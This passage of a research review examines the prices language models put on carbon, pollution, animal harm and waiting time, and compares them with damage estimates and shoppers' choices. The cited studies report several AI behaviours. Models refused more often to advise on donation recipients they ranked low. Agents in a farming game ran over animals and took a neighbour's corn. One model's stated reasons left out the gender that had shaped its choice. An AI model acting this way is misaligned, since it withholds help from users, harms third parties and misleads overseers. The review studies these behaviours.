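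The evidence doesn't support quoting any of these prices as a fixed property of a model. Even when the language stayed English, some prices tripled and others fell by more than 80%. More capable models may not have more stable prices. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had the fewest circular preferences, but in the later study, context affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least. A more capable model may be better at adapting its answers to the task, which would make it coherent within each context but less consistent between contexts. The later study covered only five models, which is too few to be sure.

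How much the instability matters depends on the options an assistant has. Suppose its carbon price varies with context between $100 and $247 a tonne, a factor of 2.47. The highest surcharge it would accept for a flight that saves 40 kg then varies between $4 and about $10, and context changes the booking only when the surcharge falls in that range. If the price instead rose elevenfold, as Mixtral's price for waiting did in French, the range would be $4 to $44, which would include both of the higher fares that the flight study tried.

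## How the prices compare with public estimates and with what people pay

A model's carbon price can be stable and still be far too low or far too high. Judging that requires an outside figure, and there are several. Governments estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, companies trade the right to emit one, and economists have measured what shoppers pay to avoid one. These figures range from about zero to 1,000 euros a tonne, so a model's price can look too low compared with one and too high compared with another.

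### Estimates of the damage

The 300 euros that Kunkel and colleagues used for comparison is Umweltbundesamt's estimate for a tonne emitted in 2024. It discounts the welfare of later generations by 1% a year. According to *Handbuch Umweltkosten*, the agency's handbook of environmental costs (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), this reduces the weight of someone's welfare to 74% after 30 years and 55% after 60. The agency's table for 2024 also gives an estimate of 880 euros, which counts all generations equally.

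The agency's newer figures of 350 and 1,000 euros for 2026 come from an adapted version of GIVE, an open-source model of the climate and the economy. GIVE projects population and economic growth and uses them to project emissions. It then calculates the warming and the rise in sea level, puts a money value on the harm and converts future harm into today's money. The results are averages over many runs because most of the inputs are uncertain.

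The agency also adjusts for income. Losing one euro hurts more where people earn 500 euros a year than where they earn 5,000, so the agency gives the poorer person's loss ten times the weight. The final figure values climate damage as if people everywhere had German incomes.

American figures are lower. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2025) cites $185 a tonne from the 2022 paper that introduced GIVE and $51 from the Biden administration's cost-benefit analyses. The $185 figure is not adjusted for income, so much of the gap between it and 1,000 euros reflects views about fairness rather than about the climate.

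All the GIVE figures may be too low, because the model covers farming, heat deaths, energy use in buildings and sea level rise but not tipping points, migration, conflict, lost biodiversity or lower productivity at work. Umweltbundesamt expects that adding such effects would raise the estimates at least tenfold, according to *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, its web page on the same values. Eser and colleagues more cautiously expect a clear increase, citing recent work by the economists Bilal and Känzig.

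### Permit prices

Permits are much cheaper. Power plants, factories and airlines in the European Union's emissions trading system need one for every tonne they emit. Kunkel and colleagues cite an average auction price of 73.43 euros for 2025. The market price had reached 86.57 euros by 19 December, according to S&P Global's *EU carbon prices hit new highs after contract rollover* (2025). It peaked at about 93.80 euros in mid-January and then fell to around 84, according to Megaproject's *EU carbon price forecasts slightly increased at the beginning of the year* (2026), a trade report based on Reuters. In late August 2026, analysts at S&P Global expected prices of 80 to 86 euros from September to December.

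A permit price reflects the cost of cutting emissions, while a damage estimate measures the harm they do. The EU limits the number of permits, and the price settles roughly where cutting one more tonne costs as much as buying a permit. If governments issued more permits, the price would fall, but each tonne would do just as much harm. Eser and colleagues refuse to substitute the cost of avoiding emissions for the damage because a less ambitious target costs less to meet, which would make the harm appear smaller. Permit prices also follow the energy market. The analysts' forecast depended on the Middle East and on how cold the last months of the year would be, neither of which changes what a tonne does to the climate.

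### What shoppers pay

Rodemeier ran an experiment in February 2020 with one of Germany's largest online supermarkets. Customers could tick a box to offset the 2.4 kg of carbon dioxide from an average delivery by paying 24 cents to a tree-planting project, which is 100 euros a tonne. The shop offered some of its roughly 255,000 visitors a lower price and others a larger offset for the same 24 cents, and it told some of them that it was paying the difference. The table shows what share of the customers who placed an order bought the offset.

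| Offer | Shop doesn't mention its contribution | Shop mentions its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg for 24 cents (no contribution) | 13.5% | – |
| 2.4 kg for 12 cents | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| 2.4 kg for 6 cents | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| 4.8 kg for 24 cents | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| 9.6 kg for 24 cents | 13.3% | 16.4% |

When the shop didn't mention its contribution, customers bought more offsets at the lowest price, but offering four times as much carbon for the same money didn't increase purchases. Customers paid for offsets, but their willingness to pay for the carbon in them was about zero. Part of the explanation may be "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given something, which doesn't depend on the amount. Customers may also have largely ignored the number of kilograms or not known how to interpret it.

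When the shop did mention its contribution, customers responded to both price and amount. Cutting the price by 18 cents raised the share of buyers by 5 percentage points, or 27.8 points per euro. Adding 7.2 kg raised it by 2.9 points, or 0.403 points per kilogram. The ratio gives a rough price for carbon, just as the ratio of two weights does in a logit model:

0.403 / 27.8 ≈ 0.0145 euros per kilogram, or 14.50 euros a tonne.

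Rodemeier's own estimate, which uses all the offers, is 16 euros. A fuller model, based on the choices of returning customers, gives 13 euros. It separates the value of the carbon from the appeal of sharing the cost with the shop.

Some months later, the shop emailed its customers a survey. Customers asked what they would pay to offset 2.4 kg said 57 cents on average, or 238 euros a tonne, about fifteen times the 16 euros. Those asked about 4.8 kg said only about 7 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers work out to roughly 133 euros a tonne, so the stated price per tonne depended heavily on the amount in the question.

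The survey and the purchases may differ partly because people who care about the climate are probably more likely to answer the survey email. The sums at the checkout were also tiny, and people might value carbon differently if they had to pay for a whole tonne.

The experiment shows why a test of models has to vary the amount of carbon as well as the surcharge. Rodemeier calculates that ignoring the amount would have overstated the shoppers' carbon price at least 19-fold. In the flight task, the cleanest flight always saved 40 kg, so we can't tell from the choices whether the premium was for the carbon saved or for the flight being the cleanest on the list.

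The price a model states may also differ from the one implied by its choices. The shoppers' fifteenfold gap doesn't predict the size or direction of that difference, because people answer surveys with imaginary money and pay at the checkout with their own, whereas a model spends nothing of its own in either case. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask a model for its price and then have the same model choose between purchases that vary in both cost and kilograms.

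### The models beside these figures

The next table compares the models' prices with public estimates and with what people pay. The flight task may have used either of two fares, so there are two possible bounds.

| | Price per tonne | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| German damage estimates for 2024 | €300 and €880 | Harm to the whole world |
| American damage estimates | $51 and $185 | Harm to the whole world |
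| EU permits, 2025 average | €73.43 | What polluters pay |
| Shoppers in a survey | €238 | What they say they would pay |
| Shoppers at the checkout | about €0, or €16 if the shop mentions its contribution | What they pay for the carbon |
| Models asked directly | mostly €50 to €200 | What a tonne costs society or should cost |
| Models that never chose the cleanest flight | at most $500 or $1,000 | The user's money against emissions |
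| Models that chose it about half the time | about $500 or $1,000, if they choose it less as its fare rises | The user's money against emissions |

The damage estimates are best compared with the models' answers about what a tonne costs society, because both refer to worldwide harm. The answers, which range from 50 to 200 euros, look low beside the German estimates but largely overlap with the range of the two American ones, which are about 44 and 158 euros at the exchange rate of December 2025 (roughly $1.17 to the euro). A model that answers 150 euros may therefore be repeating an American estimate, even though the question was in German, rather than playing down the damage.

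Permit prices are also a reasonable comparison for the answers about what a tonne *should* cost, since both are prices for polluters to pay. If the two are close, that shows at most that a model treats current policy as about strict enough.

The shoppers' 238 euros looks similar to the models' stated prices, but the comparison is weak because the shoppers were asked what they would pay themselves for one delivery, and the models were asked what a tonne costs or should cost everybody. Comparing the models' stated prices with the flight bounds is even weaker, because the two studies used different models, years and languages.

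The flight bounds can't show whether a model would pay more or less per tonne than the shoppers, because the surcharges were too large. Saving 40 kg is worth 64 cents at the shoppers' 16 euros a tonne and 12 euros at the German estimate of 300 euros a tonne. If the surcharge were between those two sums, the damage avoided would justify buying the lower-emission flight but a typical user wouldn't buy it, so an assistant would have to choose which to follow.

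#### What altitude does to the flight bounds

That calculation counts only the carbon dioxide. Burning fuel at high altitude also warms the climate in other ways, and Umweltbundesamt suggests multiplying a flight's emissions by three when nothing more precise is available. The 40 kg saved then count as 120 kg, worth 36 euros (about $42) at 300 euros a tonne, which is more than the surcharge for the cleanest flight at either fare.

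The bounds also change. A model that won't pay $20 to avoid 120 kg of emissions has a price of at most $167 a tonne, and one that won't pay $40 has a price of at most $333, or about 285 euros. By this count, the models that never chose the cleanest flight put a lower price on emissions than even the lower German estimate.

Whether this criticism is fair depends on what an assistant should know. The prompt listed only carbon dioxide, so a model that relied on the list had no reason to triple the figures. The factor of three is also an average across flights. The true factor varies with the route, the time and the weather, so the difference between two particular flights could be much larger than 120 kg, or even have the opposite sign.

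### An hour of waiting in kilograms

A carbon price also converts the models' prices for time into emissions. At 300 euros a tonne, a kilogram costs 30 cents, so a model that values an hour's wait at €5.32 should accept the wait if it saves about 18 kg:

5.32 / 0.30 ≈ 17.7 kg.

The table does this for three of the models that Cedro and colleagues tested, at three of the carbon prices above.

| Model | Price of an hour's wait | At €73.43 a tonne | At €300 a tonne | At €880 a tonne |
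|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | 2.7 kg | 0.7 kg | 0.2 kg |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | 72 kg | 18 kg | 6 kg |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | 151 kg | 37 kg | 13 kg |

Claude's and Gemini's prices for waiting differ by a factor of 55, and so do their figures in every column. Moving from the permit price to the 880-euro estimate changes each model's figure by a factor of 12, so in this example the price for waiting matters more than the choice between a market price and a strict damage estimate.

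Prices are closer together among the five newer models that He and colleagues tested, partly because that study used a narrow range of offers. These models' average prices for users in Europe were $6.30 to $20.70 an hour, or about 18 to 59 kg at 300 euros a tonne.

The values people put on their own time suggest that 20 cents is far too low. Yan and colleagues reused survey answers from American drivers, who valued an hour on the road at $6.02 to $10.56, or roughly 17 to 30 kg. GPT-4o's price for waiting is near the lower end of that range, and Claude's is somewhat above it. The comparison is only approximate, since sitting in a waiting room with snacks is different from driving.

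### Dirty air, noise and deaths

Some other harms to third parties have official prices but hardly any model prices to compare them with. Eser and colleagues put the damage from a tonne of fine particles at 128,200 euros on average, all of it harm to health. For road traffic, the figure ranges from 86,600 euros in rural areas to 511,600 in densely populated ones. A gram of fine particles from a van's exhaust therefore does about 51 cents of damage in a city, the same as 1.7 kg of carbon dioxide at 300 euros a tonne. An assistant that compares deliveries only by their carbon dioxide would miss this damage.

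The most comparable model prices are those the models stated for nitrogen, which ranged from a few euros to thousands of euros a tonne. The handbook's price for nitrogen oxides emitted to the air is 37,740 euros a tonne. Less than a third of that weight is nitrogen, so the price per tonne of nitrogen in this form is roughly 124,000 euros. Kunkel and colleagues used a similar average of 106,806 euros. Most of the models' answers are far too low by either figure.

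The handbook gives the cost of traffic noise per person per year, based on average levels over the day, evening and night. These figures are useful for planning a road, but they don't readily give a price for one hour of a van's engine running outside a bedroom.

Deaths due to heat account for 49% of the damage in the carbon price estimate of $185 a tonne. The researchers converted these deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay 30 euros to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is 3 million euros.

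Such a value is not comparable with exchange rates from the outcome comparisons, because those comparisons were about saving people for certain, not about small risks.

### The same life stories for GPT-5.4 and for people

Most comparisons between models and people use different questions for each. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this by giving GPT-5.4 the same choices as a sample of 2,907 Americans. Each choice was between short biographies of two invented people, and respondents picked the life they would prefer to have had. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death, year of birth, good health and hardship at work. They told the model that it was an adult American. The study covers only preferences about the chooser's own life, not harm to third parties.

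GPT-5.4's answers predicted a person's choices better than another person's answers did. They correlated at 0.33 with a random respondent's answers, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two respondents. This is partly because the model was more consistent. When the same pair came up again, its two answers correlated at 0.83 or higher, compared with 0.49 for people.

The researchers could also estimate how much income people and the model would give up for a longer life or an easier job. The table, calculated from the published weights, shows how far the model's valuations were from people's.

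| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Living longer | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

The prices from the model's direct answers differ from people's by amounts that could be due to chance. After reasoning, its value for a longer life differs by more than chance would plausibly explain. Reasoning therefore made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching prices. It also raised both prices, whereas in the studies by Cedro and colleagues and by Kireyev it lowered the prices of waiting and of better-reviewed hotels.

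These results are better evidence of knowledge about people than a plausible carbon price would be. The researchers questioned the model before publishing anything from the human survey, so it couldn't have been repeating published figures, as it could have been with carbon.

The agreement may not extend to other goods or to individual users. When booking hotels, GPT-5.4 put a higher price on a review point than any human estimate that Kireyev collected. Giving it a respondent's age, family situation and attitudes to money, work and risk didn't meaningfully improve its match with people's preferences. It seems able to predict what a typical American would choose, but an assistant spending a particular user's money also needs to predict what that user would choose.

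Matching people's answers could also be the wrong target for carbon. The life stories were hypothetical, and when Rodemeier's shoppers were asked a hypothetical question, they named a price about fifteen times what they actually paid. A model that reproduced their survey answers perfectly would spend up to 238 euros of their money to avoid a tonne of emissions, although their purchases suggest they would pay 16 euros at most.

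## Whether a measured price predicts what an assistant does

Comparing a model's carbon price with a permit price or a damage estimate is useful only if the model would act on its price when working as an assistant. Most of these prices come from multiple-choice questions or requests for a single number, while a working assistant writes advice in its own words or uses tools to search, compare and pay. Nobody seems to have measured a model's carbon price in a short test and then checked it against the same model's purchases. Researchers have run similar checks on other preferences, and the results depend on the kind of behaviour tested.

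### Stated prices and recommended savings

Besides asking for prices, Kunkel and colleagues asked their 31 models what people should do about heating, electricity, transport and food. They then calculated how much carbon dioxide a person would save by following the advice, and the savings ranged from less than one tonne a year to about five. Models with greener opinions gave advice that would save more, and this correlation was strong. The savings were only weakly correlated with the prices the models stated.

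A model that puts a high price on pollution won't necessarily recommend large savings. Part of the reason may be noise, because the price index averages each model's answers to all the money questions, including the erratic answers about nitrogen and phosphorus. Carbon prices alone might predict the advice better.

The strong correlation is less meaningful than it sounds, because one of the opinion questions is whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment, which is close to asking whether people should change their habits. Both sets of answers also come from the same questionnaire, so neither shows what a model would write to a user who asked for help with a heating bill. The savings don't imply a price either, since the questions don't include what the changes would cost the user.

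### Free answers and donation advice

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their fitted utilities predict a model's open-ended answers. They asked, for example, which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and less capable models did so less often.

This tests only the top of a ranking, not the amounts. A famous painting might also win in both formats just because people write about it most.

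*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a larger test. The researchers paired 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 combinations and asked five leading models which recipient in each pair they preferred. From the answers they calculated Elo scores, which rate chess players by their wins and losses. In separate conversations, a user asked the models for advice on where to donate. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the models' preferences and each kind of behaviour.

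| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The researchers measured the refusals in a version of the test without the prompting tricks they otherwise used to get an answer. They repeated each question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. A user asking about a recipient the model ranked low would therefore get more refusals, usually without knowing why.

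This is the best evidence that a preference measured in a short test carries over to advice. It is also relevant to external costs, because the user's money goes to someone else. But the first behaviour in the table is tested with nearly the same question as the original, with "prefer" changed to "donate to". The user has also decided to give the money away before asking, so the advice affects who gets it and not how much the user gives up.

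### Rewards for good work

Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular recipient. On 9,427 reading questions, two models did slightly better when they ranked the recipient highly. For the model with the clearest effect, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. On web research and hacking tasks that required tools, the recipient made no detectable difference, though the researchers note that they had too few runs to detect a small effect.

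*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a similar design for writing. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. The outcomes included lives saved and government policies, chosen from the top or bottom third of each model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Telling the models that the competition was important and they had to do well raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

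These results count against the idea that models work towards the outcomes they rank highly, but the rankings could still affect their choices. For example, an assistant might pick the cleaner of two flights even if it doesn't try harder at tasks that help the climate.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* tested choices more closely. The researchers fitted preferences to models' questionnaire answers, then used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of games that trade off a player's money against a partner's money and the environment. They chose the last round because the player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would keep. Their accuracy on the environment varied by game and model, so an environmental exchange rate from a questionnaire may predict choices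 in one game but not in another.

### An agent that can pay to avoid a harm

A farming game comes closest to a purchase that visibly harms others. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, which uses no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually uses 2 units. Hitting a rock uses 10 units, and every model avoided almost all the rocks, so they could all take fuel use into account.

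The researchers used two briefings. In one, the crew's score depended on the crops delivered and on teamwork. The other added morality to the score without defining it. The table shows how often seven of the models drove over an animal.

| Model | Morality in the score | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
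| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The researchers also varied the price of going around from 1 to 8 units, using the briefing that said morality counted toward the score. Terra still spared about 95% of the animals at 8 units, so its implied price for an animal was above 8. When the briefing didn't mention morality, Terra drove over every animal, which puts its implied price below 2. The price measured under either briefing would therefore have been a poor predictor of what Terra did under the other.

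Claude Sonnet 5 responded most clearly to the amount of fuel needed to avoid an animal. It ran over 17% of animals when going around used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. If that trend continued, it would run over half of them at roughly 12 or 13 units. This is an implied price for a harm, but nobody can convert it into money. Fuel never ran out in the game, and Terra harvested the most corn while sparing nearly every animal, so a unit of fuel was worth very little to the crew.

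The price also combines external harm with possible losses to the farmer. Half the animals were farm animals, such as pigs and chickens, and sparing them may protect the farmer's property, so the wild animals give the better measure of an external cost. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points.

### Harms that nobody points out

All the models also took corn from a neighbour's field, which was often closer. Adding morality to the score had no significant effect on how much they took. The tractor stopped and prompted the models about each animal, but not about theft. The researchers suggest that being asked directly about the animal leads the models to apply the moral criterion.

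The holiday bookings studied by Brazilek and colleagues are more like the theft, because the agent has to notice for itself that an activity harms animals. Of the four models tested on both the holiday and tractor tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding harmful bookings and the worst at sparing animals on the farm. A good result on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, though four models are too few to say much about rankings in general.

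For carbon, noticing the harm could matter as much as weighing it. Suppose a booking site shows emissions only on a details page. If an agent opens that page in 20% of bookings, and then chooses the cleaner flight 90% of the time, it books the cleaner flight in

0.20 × 0.90 = 18%

of cases, assuming it otherwise takes the cheapest. A short test with emissions in the prompt would measure only the 90%.

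No published test seems to have had an agent complete a purchase with a carbon figure on the screen or one click away. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an agent looks at a screenshot of search results in a mock shop and selects a product. A researcher could use a similar shop to show emissions next to the price in some runs, move them to a separate page in others, and record whether the agent opens that page.

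### Three readings of a measured price

A price measured in a short test may reflect a value the model holds, meaning that it gives the harm a fairly fixed weight across many kinds of decisions. The price may instead reflect the model's guess at what the user or tester expects. Or the model may be continuing the prompt with whatever usually follows such wording. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model will behave.

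| Reading | The task or wording changes, but the options don't | The user states a wish |
|---|---|---|
| A value the model holds | The price stays about the same | The price moves towards the wish, but may stop short of it |
| A guess at what someone expects | The price changes if the new prompt hints at different expectations | The price moves all the way to the wish |
| A regularity of text | The price can change even if the new words reveal nothing about anyone's wishes | The effect depends on how the wish is phrased |

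The donation advice is the result most consistent with the models holding a value, because the same ranking appeared in separate conversations and nobody had told the models to act on it. Claude Opus 4.8 is perhaps the strongest case of a model holding such a value. When the score included morality, it drove over 0.6% of animals however much it reasoned, and it had the best record of the ten models in the holiday test. But the published results don't include its behaviour on the farm when the briefing leaves out morality, the condition in which most of the other models stopped sparing animals.

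The effect of the two briefings is consistent with the models guessing what was expected of them. So is DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning under the briefing that left out morality, where it considered avoiding the animals and then noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, each drove over fewer than 1% of the animals.

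However, the models don't seem to have been trying to please a tester. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19% to 10% when it was told only that the shift was an evaluation, and Haiku 4.5's rate showed no clear change. An audit of 3,120 transcripts from the holiday test also found no evidence that models had recognised it as a test. They may have been following the stated criteria without guessing at any hidden ones.

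The best evidence for a regularity of text is a short passage in the tractor briefing that makes four points about how the tractor works and doesn't mention animals. Removing it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4% and Sonnet 5's from 18% to about 3%. Adding filler of the same length to the shortened briefing made no difference, so the content of the passage mattered. The researchers think the passage makes the model answer like a driver following operating instructions. The model could still be guessing what its employer cares about, since an employer who lists the machine's rules may seem to care mostly about those rules. Either explanation could also account for the shifts between news articles, essays and Reddit posts.

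There has been less testing of how a user's stated wishes affect a model's choices. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models ethical dilemmas and then prompted them to favour the value they had originally decided against. When the prompt conveyed this preference through a few examples, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed its choice in only 44% of cases. Models followed the preference much more often when the prompt stated it explicitly. If models were purely guessing what the user wanted, they should have picked up the preference from the examples too, though these models are old and newer ones may be better at this.

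Asking a model for its reasons won't settle whether a measured price predicts what it does, because its explanation can omit a factor that affected its choice. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a model picking a partner for someone favoured looks when choosing for a man and financial success when choosing for a woman, but its explanation never mentioned gender.

The interpretations can all be partly true, and how much each one explains probably differs between models. The safest way to predict an assistant's behaviour is to measure the price with the company's full instructions, the real tools and the kind of request its users make.

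Developers' published rules for their models could provide another check. If the rules set a price of $100 a tonne, a researcher could test whether the model's choices switch near that figure. A general duty to weigh harm to others would be much harder to test, because a model that switches at $20 and one that switches at $900 could both comply. Researchers should therefore check whether the current rules give a number before deciding what would count as a failure.
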